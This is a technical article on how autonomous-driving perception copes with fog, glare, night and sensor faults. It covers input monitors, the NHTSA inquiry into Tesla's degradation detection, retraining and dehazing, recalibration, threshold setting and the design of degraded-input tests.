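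A monitor that accepts 95% of ordinary images raises a false alarm on the other 5%. At ten frames per second, this averages one false alarm every two seconds. Requiring an alarm to persist for a full second would remove many of these, but a car travelling at 30 metres per second would cover 30 metres in that time.

### Unusual images and failed perception

Keser and colleagues checked whether unusual images were also harder to interpret. They took segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes and tested them on images of Indian roads. For the ResNet-50 version, mean IoU rose from 43.6% on all the images to 49.4% on the quarter most like the training data.

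The monitor therefore provided only a little information about perception errors. The rejected three-quarters of images would have scored about 42% if mean IoU averaged evenly over images, which is only approximately true. A vehicle would have discarded most of its images to avoid a difference of about 8 points. The test also compared one country's roads with another's rather than clear images with degraded ones, and it did not include a simpler filter based on the network's own confidence.

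A monitor's alarm rate in snow or rain does not show how often a detector fails there. On ACDC, the best monitor flagged 96% of the snow images as unusual, yet the five detectors that Mahin and colleagues tested found a slightly higher share of the cars in snow than in clear weather. In rain, the detectors missed more pedestrians than in clear weather, but the monitor accepted 35% of the images as ordinary. The two studies used different training data, so this comparison is not a direct test.

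Neither study matches individual alarms with the objects a detector missed at its operating threshold. Aher's health index mostly measures how damaged an image is, and the benchmark's monitors measure how unfamiliar it is. These measures are related to perception failure but don't give its probability.

False alarms also matter more when failures are rare. Suppose perception is unsafe for 20 of every 1,000 minutes of driving. A monitor that catches 95% of those minutes and raises a false alarm in 5% of the others would give 19 correct alarms and 49 false ones. About 72% of its alarms would be false, and drivers might learn to ignore them.

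### Tesla's degradation detection system

US regulators are investigating Tesla's degradation detection system, which is meant to recognise when poor visibility impairs FSD and to warn the driver. Tesla introduced the system in mid-2021, when it began dropping radar, and installed it on existing cars through a software update. How the system detects impairment is not publicly known, but NHTSA has asked for the training data and classification thresholds of two components, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker, which suggests that they are trained to recognise particular conditions.

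The fatal crash in the investigation happened on 28 November 2023, when a Tesla using FSD struck a pedestrian. Tesla reported the crash seven months later, on 27 June 2024, under NHTSA's standing order on crash reporting. It began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. The timing suggests a connection, but the public documents do not give Tesla's reason for the update.

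NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2024, covering about 2.4 million vehicles and four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. On 18 March 2026, it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. By then it had counted nine crashes, and it planned to examine six more recent incidents that might be related. NHTSA must take this step before it can seek a recall, according to a Reuters report in Malay Mail.

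NHTSA found that warnings were missing or came too late in the crashes it reviewed. In each of the additional crashes revealed in Tesla's responses, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, so the monitor that should have triggered the warning failed together with the perception software. Because both depend on the same cameras, agreement between them is weak evidence that the road is clear.

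NHTSA is still investigating whether the system has a safety defect. It is concerned that both the original and updated versions fail to detect poor visibility or to warn drivers properly. It has less evidence about the updated version, because in March it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Tesla's analysis indicated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, though not necessarily prevented them, if the cars had had it. The analysis also suggests that the update would have made no difference to the other six.

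We also cannot calculate a failure rate from these nine crashes, because the public documents do not show how often FSD drove through glare or dust, or how often it warned drivers in time. NHTSA believes crashes could have been under-reported, because Tesla described limitations in its data and labelling that prevented it from consistently identifying all crashes with FSD engaged.

NHTSA lists no owner complaints for the engineering analysis, although it received many about phantom braking. Drivers notice when a car brakes for no reason, but they may not notice that the software has missed something unless the car comes close to hitting it.

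### How much warning a driver needs

A correct alarm can still come too late. For a car travelling at speed $v$, a driver who takes time $t_r$ to react and brakes with deceleration $a$ needs this distance to stop:

$$d=v\,t_r+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour), with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car takes about 109 metres to stop: 45 metres before the brakes take effect and about 64 metres while braking. If a stationary vehicle blocks the lane and the warning comes 2 seconds before impact, the car is 60 metres away. The driver has 15 metres left to brake after reacting, and the car hits the vehicle at about 26 metres per second.

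The reaction time makes a large difference:

| Reaction time | Stopping distance | Warning needed | Impact speed after a 2-second warning |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.0 s | 94 m | 3.1 s | 22 m/s |
| 1.5 s | 109 m | 3.6 s | 26 m/s |
| 2.5 s | 139 m | 4.6 s | 30 m/s |

A driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react does not brake before the impact. If the vehicle ahead is moving at 20 metres per second, however, the closing speed is only 10 metres per second, and a driver with a 1.5-second reaction time needs 2.2 seconds of warning. These figures assume a dry road and a driver who brakes fully as soon as they react.

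Aher's leads are measured in severity, so they do not show whether a driver would have enough time. If severity rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a minute, as it might in thickening fog, a lead of 0.47 gives 28 seconds. If it rises over 2 seconds, as it might when a car leaves a tunnel and faces low sun, the same lead gives less than 1 second. The rise would have to take almost 8 seconds for that lead to give the 3.6 seconds in the example.

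In thick fog, even an early warning may not be enough unless the car slows down. With 50 metres of visibility, a driver who brakes as in the example can stop within that distance only if the car is travelling below about 18 metres per second, or 65 kilometres per hour. An input monitor that slowed the car as visibility fell would help before anyone knew whether there was an obstacle ahead.

### The July request and Tesla's position

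On 2 July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for many of the measurements needed to judge the system. For each type of poor visibility, it asked how long the system takes to detect the obstruction after it comes into view, and how long it then takes to issue any alert. For each crash, it asked how long before the crash the last alert came and how fast the car was going at impact. It also asked how many correct and false alarms the system's components produce, and required Tesla to list any conditions the system cannot detect.

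In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asked why, and whether Tesla had tested how the change affected drivers' ability to respond. A quieter alert may annoy drivers less when it is false, but a driver looking away from the screen is more likely to miss it.

NHTSA also requested material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of using cameras alone. The letter does not describe the document's contents, and the title alone is little evidence of whether Tesla's engineers thought radar would have prevented these crashes.

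NHTSA's investigation may leave out some important losses of visibility. It covers only conditions that the car cannot clear, and NHTSA notes that wipers may clear ordinary rain and headlights may deal with darkness. But in tests by Mahin and colleagues, night caused the largest losses.

Tesla says that FSD is an assistance system and that drivers must pay attention and intervene when necessary. NHTSA questions whether the company's public statements are consistent with this. It asked Tesla to explain 15 examples, including one in which Musk replied to a video about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight by posting that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions".

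According to NHTSA, Tesla said on an April 2025 earnings call that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the performance loss caused by glare. If this means using the sensor's raw measurements, it could preserve detail that later image processing would discard. But it could not recover detail where photosites were already full or dust blocked the view. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the test results and for a list of the cars and software versions that use the feature.

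Tesla argues that FSD reduces crashes overall. According to its figures, reported in Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026), Teslas travelled 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions with FSD engaged, compared with about 2.1 million when driven manually with active safety features. Senator Markey's office (2026), citing a Reuters investigation, told NHTSA in June that Tesla appeared to have used misleading and incomplete safety statistics.

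A serious weakness in poor visibility could barely affect the overall crash rate, even if that rate is measured accurately. If 2% of miles involved glare, fog or dust, and the crash risk on those miles were ten times as high, the overall crash rate would be only 18% higher than the rate in good visibility.

Tesla began releasing FSD version 15 to early-access users in November. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces the release notes, which list an upgraded vision encoder and improved speed handling in bad weather. Tesla credits the encoder with improving the rate of critical interventions by a factor of 25, but this figure does not measure how often the software recognises that its cameras are impaired. The notes also list less strict driver monitoring in the faster driving profiles, where drivers have the least room to brake after a late warning.

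Tesla's reply to NHTSA was due on 12 August 2026. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) still described the case as an engineering analysis. As of 5 December, NHTSA had not announced a recall or a decision to close the investigation, and no reply from Tesla was public.

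## Retraining, recalibrating and resetting the threshold

An input monitor can flag poor images but does not improve them. Engineers can prepare for poor images by training the detector on degraded data, cleaning each image before detection, correcting the confidence scores or changing the operating threshold. The first two methods can change which objects the detector finds, while the last two only change how the vehicle treats boxes the detector has already produced.

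### Training on degraded data

In the earlier fog example, a detector trained in clear weather gave a score of 0.91 to a feature that should have scored 0.14. With foggy training images, the encoder can learn to use features that survive fog, such as a coarse outline, and the scoring layer can learn how much evidence those features provide.

The scores will still be wrong if the features don't show whether there is fog. Suppose half the training views are clear and half are foggy. The pedestrian feature then fires in 750 views with a pedestrian and 1,943 without, so a network that cannot tell clear air from fog learns a score of 0.28 for both. This score is far too low in clear air and twice as high as it should be in fog.

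Panwar and colleagues compared training on fog with cleaning the images first. They trained a YOLOv8m detector on clear simulated images and tested it in three densities of fog, with and without dehazing (software that removes fog from an image). They also trained a separate detector for each density. In clear weather, the clear-trained detector had a mean average precision of 0.692. In fog, the results were:

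| Method | Light fog | Moderate fog | Dense fog |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Trained on clear images | 0.561 | 0.459 | 0.272 |
| Trained on clear images, best dehazing | 0.627 | 0.559 | 0.438 |
| Trained on the same fog | 0.693 | 0.716 | 0.647 |

Training on fog recovered almost 90% of the loss in dense fog and all of it in thinner fog. In dense fog, it raised recall from 0.253 to 0.591 and precision from 0.689 to 0.851, so the detector found more objects and a smaller share of its detections were false.

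Real fog would probably be harder for the detectors. The same formula generated both the training and test fog, each detector was tested only at the density it was trained on, and the dataset has no pedestrian labels.

Some of the labels may also reward guessing. The dataset labels vehicles up to 100 metres away in every version of a scene. In the dense fog, an object at that distance keeps 0.25% of its contrast, which is less than one step in an image with 256 brightness levels. A detector that reports such a vehicle gets credit even though the image could not have shown it. Deleting the label would be no better, because it would teach the detector that the space is empty. Leaving such regions out of the training penalty would avoid both problems.

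Training on a single fog density can reduce performance at another. In a second experiment, a lidar detector trained only on dense fog scored 0.896 in light fog, while one trained on a mix of densities scored 0.928. The mix also did slightly better in dense fog, at 0.783 against 0.764. These gaps are uncertain because the team used the same test images to choose the best version of each detector and to report its results. No training mix exceeded 0.79 in dense fog, where the lidar returned almost nothing from beyond 36 metres.

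In *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog*, Pouladi, Ahsani and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about detecting small drones. Fog mainly caused missed detections, and the most consistent remedy was to replace at least 30% of the clear training images with foggy versions.

Retraining only the encoder can create the same kind of mismatch as compressing it because the later layers then receive different candidate boxes and features, as Deshmukh and colleagues point out.

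### Cleaning the image before detection

Dehazing can help a detector that was not trained on fog, because it makes a foggy image look more like the training images. Dehazing cannot add information about the road that the foggy image lacks. In the comparison above, the best dehazing method recovered 40 to 50% of the lost performance. *PhysDNet* (2026) reports that a newer method recovered 55% on real driving images with heavy artificial fog.

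Restoring an image more faithfully does not always help the detector. Panwar and colleagues adapted a dehazing network to their simulated fog, and its output was much closer to the original clear images than the output of a simple method from 2009. The detector performed about equally well on both outputs.

Dehazing can also make detection worse when there is no fog. In *From Fog to Failure*, Kumar and Chadha (2025) added a dehazing stage that raised one detector's mean average precision in fog from 0.485 to 0.615, but lowered it on clear images from 0.564 to 0.490. They suspect that their dehazing network distorts clear images because it trained mainly on foggy ones. A simpler network in the same study improved detection on clear images too, so this loss is avoidable. An input monitor could also switch dehazing on only when there is fog.

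A detector trained on fog has less to gain from dehazing. Pouladi and colleagues used a detector trained on a half-foggy dataset to track a drone in a heavily fogged video. Dehazing the video reduced tracking accuracy from 0.578 to 0.108. Together with a second published score, this implies at least 30 false detections for every 100 real drone positions. Other detectors tracked the drone better in the same video after dehazing, so this result illustrates a possible failure rather than a typical outcome.

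The greater risk comes from generative restoration, which fills in missing detail with patterns learned from other images. In *How far have we gone in Generative Image Restoration?* (Yin, Hu and colleagues, 2026), 56 people rated 7,080 images restored by 20 models. General image generators and diffusion models, which build an image by gradually removing noise, sometimes added too much detail. Older generative networks and models trained to match the original pixels never did. Most models had trouble with small faces, crowds and text.

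Ordinary measures of image quality do not reveal such inventions. Ryou, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *VHA*, asked 200 people to rate how much the content of 540 restored images differed from the originals. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of pixel differences, correlated with their ratings at only 0.16. In one example, the ratio was higher for a version in which a building had become a rock formation. The team's method, which asks a vision-language model about details of both images, had a correlation of 0.62. It needs the undamaged original, so engineers could use it in testing but not in a moving car.

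Invented detail is easier to measure on licence plates because each plate has one correct reading. In *Mapping License Plate Recoverability Under Extreme Viewing Angles for Opportunistic Urban Sensing*, Adamenko, Ben Aharon and colleagues (2026) restored images of plates photographed from steep angles. On real plates, restoration raised the share read without error by 15 to 38 percentage points. Non-generative networks did better than generative ones, and the team observed invented detail in its diffusion model's output.

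None of these studies tested a driving system for invented cars or pedestrians. In principle, a generative model could turn a grey patch into a sharp pedestrian or into plain road, and the detector would then give a high score to a clear picture of something the camera never recorded. An input monitor should check the original image because the restored one may look perfect.

### Correcting the confidence scores

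Recalibration leaves the detector unchanged and adjusts its scores afterwards. Temperature scaling, the simplest common method, divides the detector's total $z$ by a number $T$ before converting it to a score:

$$s_T=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z/T}}$$

Engineers choose the temperature $T$ that gives the lowest penalty on labelled images kept out of training. A temperature above 1 moves every score towards 0.5. With $T=2$, for example, a score of 0.91 becomes 0.76 and a score of 0.09 becomes 0.24.

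In the pedestrian example, the clear-weather scores are already correct, so a temperature fitted on clear images is 1 and changes nothing in fog. Even a temperature fitted in fog could not solve the problem, because the feature produces $z=2.35$ when it should produce $-1.85$, and dividing a positive number by a positive temperature never makes it negative. At an operating threshold of 0.5, the detector would still report all 1,900 phantoms.

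More flexible methods could correct the score to 0.14 if engineers fitted them on foggy images. Platt scaling also adds a constant to the total, and isotonic regression learns a rising curve from old scores to new ones. But the feature would still fire for 300 pedestrians and 1,900 other objects, and all 2,200 would receive the same score. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector would report none of them, which would eliminate the phantoms but raise the number of missed pedestrians from 200 to all 500.

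Beemelmanns and colleagues designed Query2Uncertainty to adapt the correction to unfamiliar data. Their 3D detectors describe each candidate object with 256 numbers. A normalising flow, which some input monitors also use, estimates how common that description was among correctly detected training objects. In the version based on temperature scaling, this estimate adjusts the temperature for each object.

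The team fitted each correction on clean recordings, separately for each class, and tested it on other recordings with and without corruption. The table gives the average calibration error in per cent:

| Correction | Camera, clean | Camera, corrupted | Lidar, clean | Lidar, corrupted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 8.6 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| Temperature scaling | 5.3 | 10.3 | 7.8 | 13.4 |
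| Isotonic regression | 3.0 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 7.1 |
| Isotonic regression, adapted | 3.0 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 6.9 |

A correction fitted on clean data still helped on corrupted data, but lost much of its benefit. With ordinary isotonic regression, the camera detector's error more than doubled under corruption, and the lidar detector's almost quadrupled. Adapting the correction reduced the error by only another 0.2 points.

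Individual conditions showed larger effects than the averages, in both directions. For the camera detector, adaptation reduced the error in darkness from 8.4% to 6.5% but increased it in fog from 5.9% to 6.9%. Adaptation was more useful after a change of city. A detector trained and calibrated in Boston had an error of 5.1% in Singapore with ordinary isotonic regression and 3.6% with the adapted version.

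The team capped changes to the adapted temperature at 20% to prevent excessive corrections. In the pedestrian example, the maximum change would lower the score only from 0.91 to 0.88. Mean average precision on clean data stayed within 0.2 points of its original value, as expected, because the method adjusts scores and finds no new objects.

An ensemble estimates uncertainty by comparing the outputs of several copies of a detector, each trained from different random initial weights. If the copies disagree about an object, its confidence score should fall. However, copies trained on the same clear images may all detect the same nonexistent object in fog.

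Ensembles did poorly in the same study, even on clean data. An ensemble of six copies of the camera detector had a calibration error of 9.1%, against 8.6% for a single copy, and mean average precision fell from 38.3% to 33.2%. Beemelmanns and colleagues blame the software that merged the copies' boxes, because it often combined neighbouring objects such as traffic cones. The software also discarded any box that only one copy produced, which could turn a doubtful detection into a miss. The result is stronger evidence against this way of merging boxes than against ensembles in general.

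### Setting a threshold with a limit on misses

Conformal risk control doesn't need accurate probabilities. It uses labelled images to choose a threshold that keeps the average share of missed objects below a limit:

1. Engineers choose the limit $\alpha$, for example 20%.
2. They run the detector on $n$ labelled calibration images that it did not train on.
3. For each possible threshold $\tau$, they calculate the share of objects missed in each image and average these shares to get $\hat R(\tau)$.
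4. They select the highest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R(\tau)+\frac{1}{n+1}\leq\alpha$$

The extra term allows for the detector missing everything in the next image. With a 20% limit, the average miss rate on the calibration images can be at most 19.2% if there are 99 images and 11.1% if there are 9.

This threshold keeps the expected share of objects missed in a new image at or below $\alpha$, provided that the new image could just as well have been one of the calibration images, so a threshold set on clear days has no such guarantee at night. Even when that condition holds, the limit applies to an average, and a car could miss a share of objects far above $\alpha$ throughout a drive in a fog bank. The calculation also counts missing a distant parked car the same as missing a pedestrian in the same image.

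Taylor and colleagues applied this method to YOLOv8x with a 20% limit. On DAWN, a set of real traffic images in bad weather, a single threshold for all conditions missed 25% of objects in fog. Separate thresholds for fog, rain, snow and sand kept the miss rate at about 19% in each condition, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image.

The method produced many more false alarms at night. In the BDD100K result described earlier, which came from the same method, the separate thresholds needed to meet the 20% limit at night produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. The method also requires the vehicle to identify the current condition, and the team's camera-based weather estimators could not reliably distinguish fog from other weather.

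### Weighing misses against false alarms

A limit on misses leaves the number of false alarms uncontrolled. Taylor and colleagues therefore propose a rule based on the relative cost of the two errors. Let $\lambda$ be the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one miss, and let $p$ be the probability that a box contains a real object. Keeping the box has an expected cost of $1-p$, and dropping it has an expected cost of $\lambda p$. Keeping it is the better choice when

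$$1-p\leq\lambda p\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p\geq\frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

With $\lambda=1$, the vehicle keeps boxes with a probability of at least 0.5. With $\lambda=20$, the cut-off falls to $1/21$, or about 0.048. In the fog example, the correct probability of a pedestrian is 0.14 when the feature fires and 0.026 when it does not. For 10,000 foggy views, the choices cost:

| Rule | Misses | False alarms | Cost, $\lambda=1$ | Cost, $\lambda=20$ |
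|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Never report a pedestrian | 500 | 0 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Report when the feature fires | 200 | 1,900 | 2,100 | 5,900 |
| Always report a pedestrian | 0 | 9,500 | 9,500 | 9,500 |

The rule minimizes expected loss in both cases, but only if it receives the correct probabilities. Given the uncorrected score of 0.91, it would report a pedestrian whenever the feature fired, even with $\lambda=1$, and incur four times the necessary loss.

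Taylor and colleagues estimate $p$ with a separate model that uses the box's score, size and position, its overlap with other boxes, and some of the detector's internal features. They fitted it on 21,831 BDD100K images and report a calibration error of 0.11 percentage points on other images from that dataset. The training images contained about 150 boxes each, most of them probably with scores near zero, so low-scoring boxes may lower this figure too. In the DAWN fog images, 17% of the boxes with estimates near a cut-off of 9.1% were real. The model's estimates were therefore too low there, and the rule would drop some boxes worth keeping.

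The weather-specific thresholds and the fitted probability model already exist. The team has not yet run its full comparison with simpler rules, tested separate recalibration for each condition, or combined the cost rule with conformal risk control. The cost rule currently does not guarantee a limit on misses.

Choosing $\lambda$ is a judgement about safety, and different actions may need different values. A false alarm that makes the car ease off the accelerator is much less dangerous than one that triggers emergency braking in front of a lorry. A planner could use $\lambda=20$ for slowing down and $\lambda=1$ for braking hard, so that the car would slow down for a box with a probability of 0.14 but not brake hard.

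### When no threshold is acceptable

Sometimes no threshold can meet the limit on missed objects, and the vehicle has to change how it drives. Taylor and colleagues found that 11 to 18% of objects had no matching box even with the minimum score set at 0.001, so no threshold could meet a 10% limit.

Slowing down reduces the distance at which the vehicle must detect an obstacle. An automated car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs 39 metres to stop from 72 km/h and 19 metres from 47 km/h. In fog with 50 metres of visibility, an object keeps about 10% of its contrast at 39 metres and 33% at 19 metres. A threshold that fails for distant objects might therefore be acceptable for the nearer ones that matter at the lower speed. Slowing down helps much less if mud covers the lens, and it increases the risk of a collision from behind.

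An automated system can hand over control only if someone is able to drive. In an assisted car the driver only needs a timely warning, but at Level 3 the person may have been reading. If that person needs 10 seconds to take over, a car at 72 kilometres per hour travels another 200 metres, so the system must request the handover while its perception is still good enough to drive that distance safely. In thick fog, the person may also see little better than the cameras.

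A robotaxi with no one at the wheel has to stop by itself. Stopping in the lane is quick, but the vehicle becomes a stationary obstacle that other drivers may not see either. Pulling onto the hard shoulder is usually safer, but the vehicle must first check that the shoulder is empty, using the same degraded sensors. Radar, a stored map and recent tracks can help for a short time. The vehicle should start looking for a place to stop while it can still check that the place is clear.

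## How to build a test with degraded inputs

A retrained detector, a new threshold or an input monitor can work well in clear weather and fail in fog. A team therefore has to test the whole system on degraded data, in a way that separates evidence-based detections from guesses. It could follow this procedure:

1. List the degradations that the ODD allows and those that a sensor failure analysis predicts.
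2. Set several severities for each one in physical units, including at least one beyond the ODD limit.
3. Produce each scene clean and degraded, with and without the object, and add blank inputs.
4. Fix the software version, the operating threshold and the monitor's alarm threshold.
5. Record phantom detections, false clears, calibration, alarms and vehicle behaviour separately for each condition.
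6. Repeat the test with lasting faults, combined faults and closed-loop driving.
7. Rerun everything after any change to the encoder, compression, camera or image processing.

### Degradations and their severities

The team takes its list of weather and light conditions from the ODD and its list of sensor failures from a failure analysis. In that analysis, engineers ask how each part of a sensor could fail, how the failure would change the data and whether the vehicle would detect it. The 26 camera failures that Ceccarelli and Secci list are a good starting point. Severities beyond the ODD limit also matter because fog can thicken during a journey, and the vehicle has to detect that it has left its permitted conditions.

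| Degradation | Found through | Unit of severity |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | ODD | Visibility in metres |
| Rain | ODD | Millimetres per hour, with drop sizes |
| Darkness | ODD | Lux (light falling on the object) |
| Low sun | ODD | Degrees between the sun and the camera's line of sight |
| Dirty lens | Failure analysis | Share of the lens covered, and share of light that still passes |
| Misaligned camera | Failure analysis | Degrees |
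| Late frames | Failure analysis | Milliseconds |
| Worn lidar cover | Failure analysis | Share of points left on a standard target |

Degradation levels need units because papers use words such as "moderate" differently. *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling* (2026) calls fog densities of 0.03 and 0.06 "light" and "moderate". Panwar and colleagues use the same two numbers for moderate and dense fog. If both papers measure density per metre, the visibilities are about 100 and 50 metres.

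The same kind of simulated weather can have very different effects depending on the software that generates it. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) applied three fog models to one lidar recording. At the models' most harmful settings, 87%, 73% and 52% of the original detections remained.

A team can often convert an arbitrary setting into visibility. It places a black-and-white board at a known distance $d$ in the simulated scene and measures the share $t$ of the board's contrast that remains. If the fog follows Koschmieder's law, the visibility is

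$$V=\frac{3}{\beta}=\frac{-3d}{\ln t}$$

A board at 50 metres that keeps 22% of its contrast implies a visibility of about 100 metres. The team can compare that distance with the ODD limit, which it could not do with a label like "fog level 3".

### Matched scenes and controls

Panwar and colleagues point out that recordings of natural fog rarely come with a clear version of the same scene. Traffic and lighting also change along with the weather. Matched pairs, which show the same scene with and without fog, remove these differences. FogDrive, the dataset by Panwar and colleagues, has about 660 simulated scenes, each in clear air and in three densities of fog.

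The true positions of objects should come from the simulator, satellite positioning or a surveyed track, because people labeling foggy images may miss pedestrians hidden by the fog.

Scenes with the object removed extend the earlier counterfactual test from one image to many. Suppose two detectors each report a pedestrian in 60 of 100 foggy scenes that contain one. In the same scenes without the pedestrian, the first detector reports one 5 times and the second 55 times. With $h$ as the share of reports when the pedestrian is present and $f$ as the share when the pedestrian is absent, the difference

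$$D=h-f$$

is 0.55 for the first detector and 0.05 for the second. Their recall is identical, but the second detector is mostly guessing.

In simulation, the team can delete the pedestrian along with the shadow. On a track, it can repeat the run without the dummy. If it has to edit recorded images, it can also paint over an equally large patch of empty road to check whether the editing itself has side effects. Painting over the empty road should not change the output.

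A blank input replaces the whole image with black or grey. The image is then the same whether or not a pedestrian is there, so $D$ must be zero apart from any randomness in the software. If a model still scores well on blank images, as several did in DriveBench, the answers must be predictable from the questions or the choice of scenes. Repeating the last good frame is also a useful test, because a frozen image looks sharp and normal.

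When a camera image is blank, the vehicle should raise an alarm and change how it drives rather than return an empty object list. If it carries on as though the road were clear, the team should record a false clear, even if the road is empty.

### What to record

The team should score the system at the operating threshold it will use on the road, and it must choose that threshold using data that is not in the test.

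A combined error count can hide a dangerous change. If phantom detections fall from 20 to 5 while false clears rise from 20 to 35, the total stays at 40. Calibration also needs a separate figure that covers only detections above the threshold.

The team should also match alarms with errors scene by scene, because the most important number is how often the system is wrong without an alarm. If a monitor raises an alarm in 90% of foggy scenes, the other 10% could still include most of the scenes in which the detector misses a pedestrian.

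For a moving car, the record should include when each alarm began, how hard the car braked, how close it came to the object and the speed of any impact. It should also include the distance at which detection became stable, because the car may release the brakes if the object disappears from its list of detected objects.

### DRIVE-C

*DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) provides a ready-made set of matched videos. In April 2026, Aher filmed roads in Michigan with an action camera behind the windscreen and selected ten clips of 128 frames, including three from urban streets at night. Aher then applied twelve degradations to each clip at five severities, producing 600 degraded clips aligned pixel by pixel with the originals. Each file comes with the settings used to make it, so other teams can reproduce or combine the degradations.

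The 600 clips all come from about 43 seconds of driving, so they cover many kinds of degradation but few scenes. Each clip has only one degradation, and the severities, from 0.08 to 0.75, have no physical unit. Each clip lasts 4.3 seconds, which is too short to test a ten-second handover to a driver.

The dataset has no object labels, so a team could use a detector's output on the clean clip as the reference and count how many of those detections also appear in the degraded clip. This would measure how much the output changes, but it would not reveal pedestrians that the detector missed in the clean clip. The team would have to label the clips to find those errors.

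DRIVE-C shows why tests of monitors need clean night scenes as a control. Aher tested a network that estimates the camera health index described earlier, where 1 means undamaged. The ten clean clips should have scored 1 but averaged 0.38. At least six of them would have set off a false alarm at the 0.8 threshold from Aher's other study. Two of the night clips scored only 0.15 and 0.18 because the network mistook ordinary darkness for dark image corners.

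The network also misjudged how severely the clips were degraded. It gave the mildest fog, which Aher describes as barely perceptible, an average index of 0.06. As sensor noise increased from the lowest severity to the highest, the estimated index rose from 0.39 to 0.46 when it should have fallen.

All three night scenes are in the test half of the dataset, so a team that sets an alarm threshold using only the development half would set it without any night images. This split is a demanding test of a new condition, but a poor way to choose a threshold for night driving.

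### A simulated approach to a stop sign

A February 2026 study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested whether detectors could recognise a stop sign in time for a car to stop. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) simulated a car approaching the sign at 30 miles per hour (48 km/h), ran five detectors on the camera images and averaged their scores for the sign. The detectors passed if their average score reached 0.75 before the car was 25.55 metres from the sign, the car's stopping distance on a dry road, and stayed at or above 0.75 after that.

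The first set of tests combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four levels of obstruction:

$$3^5\times4=972\text{ scenarios}$$

A second set added 1,056 scenarios with more extreme weather and other obstructions. Of the weather conditions, fog and low sun did the most harm. In one scenario with full cloud, heavy rain, fog, a low sun and a tree in front of the sign, the average score rose above 0.75 at about 20 metres, fell below it, and stayed above it only from about 8 metres. A test that recorded only the first detection would have missed the drop.

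The clear-weather controls help separate the effects of weather and obstruction. With a parked ambulance partly hiding the sign in clear weather, the average score reached 0.75 only within about 13.5 metres. Adding heavy rain reduced that distance to 11 to 12 metres. The ambulance therefore caused most of the delay, and the rain added only about 2 metres.

The pass rule was strict about detection scores. If four detectors scored the sign at 0.9 and the fifth missed it, the average would be 0.72 and the system would fail. However, Vassilev and colleagues used the dry-road stopping distance even in rain. For a driver with a one-second reaction time, their formula gives about 26 metres on dry asphalt and 51 metres on wet asphalt. Some of the rainy scenarios that passed might therefore have failed if the test had used the wet-road distance.

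The study also used disagreement between the detectors to indicate uncertainty. In a check with a real car at 25 miles per hour, a person stood partly in front of the sign. At the stopping distance of 19 metres, all five detectors missed the sign, giving it scores near zero, so they agreed almost perfectly. Agreement between models is therefore a poor substitute for an input monitor.

Vassilev and colleagues describe no scenes with the sign removed, so the study measures late and missed detections but not detections of signs that aren't there. The simulator's fog setting is a percentage rather than a visibility distance, and the simulated images lack the motion blur of a real camera. The real-car check had two runs, which can support the simulation only in broad terms.

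### What each source of test data can prove

A team can get degraded data in four ways:

| Source | What the team controls | What a result can prove | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted recordings | The exact change to each image | Whether that change alone alters the output | Artificial damage, and no response from the vehicle |
| Simulation | The scene, traffic and degradation | How errors affect driving in the simulated world | Simplified images and physics |
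| Track or weather chamber | Real sensors, known targets and approximate weather | How this hardware behaves in those conditions | Few scenes, and imperfect rain or fog |
| Natural bad weather | The route and little else | Whether the system handles the conditions it met | No exact repeats or matched clear scenes |

Corrupted recordings are cheap, but their results do not always carry over to real weather. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared the two using segmentation networks trained on clear city streets. They measured each network's accuracy on artificially corrupted images and on real images from ACDC. They then calculated how closely the two sets of results matched across the networks, where a correlation of 1 would be a perfect match:

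| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---:|
| Average of 15 types | All ACDC images | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial corruptions are a reliable proxy overall. The average correlation supports using them to choose between networks, but not to predict how well a network will do in real weather, because two tests can rank networks in the same order even if accuracy falls by 5 points in one and 40 in the other. Networks that are better in clear weather may also do better in both tests, which would raise the correlation.

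The fog results were probably weak because the standard fog corruption lays a cloudy pattern over the whole picture regardless of distance, whereas real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. The night results were probably weak because the standard brightness corruption, used to stand in for darkness, makes images lighter. A fog corruption that depends on distance might match real fog better, but this study did not test one.

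Weather chambers expose real sensors to water and fog under controlled conditions. A hall used in the European ROADVIEW project can produce rain of up to 120 millimetres per hour, fog that cuts visibility to about 7 metres, and night-time lighting, according to CCAM's *ROADVIEW Advances Automated Driving in Rain, Fog and Snow*.

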